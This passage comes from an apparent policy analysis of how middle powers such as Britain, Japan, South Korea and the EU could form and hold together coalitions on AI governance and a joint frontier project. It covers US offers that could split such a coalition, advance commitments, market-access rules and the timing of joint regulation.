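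Leicht is the most explicit about offers meant to split a coalition. Washington might offer Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a frontier project. The remaining members should therefore commit most of their money, talent and computing sites in advance, in a way that is hard to reverse. These commitments work like the deposits in the earlier bloc models. A cheaper safeguard, also drawn from those models, is to design the project so that it can survive the loss of a member. That may be impossible for a frontier model if the EU provides most of the money.

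These papers give much less attention to what members hide from one another. A state negotiating privately with Washington has good reason to look loyal until it leaves. LaForge and Orr's plan is less vulnerable to such departures than a joint frontier project, because a market-access rule can continue without a departing member as long as the remaining markets are large enough.

**Choosing when to act.** ECFR would postpone joint regulation until members have built something together, while LaForge and Orr want a common safety agenda before the Geneva summit. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, advises focusing on national interests instead of global governance. Bremmer (2026) warns that the United States and China will use the delay to lock countries into bilateral arrangements that are hard to reverse. Investment treaties support this warning, because earlier bilateral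 deals weakened developing countries' position in negotiations on a common text. States that want to be able to negotiate jointly later could therefore put short terms or exit clauses in the separate deals they sign now.
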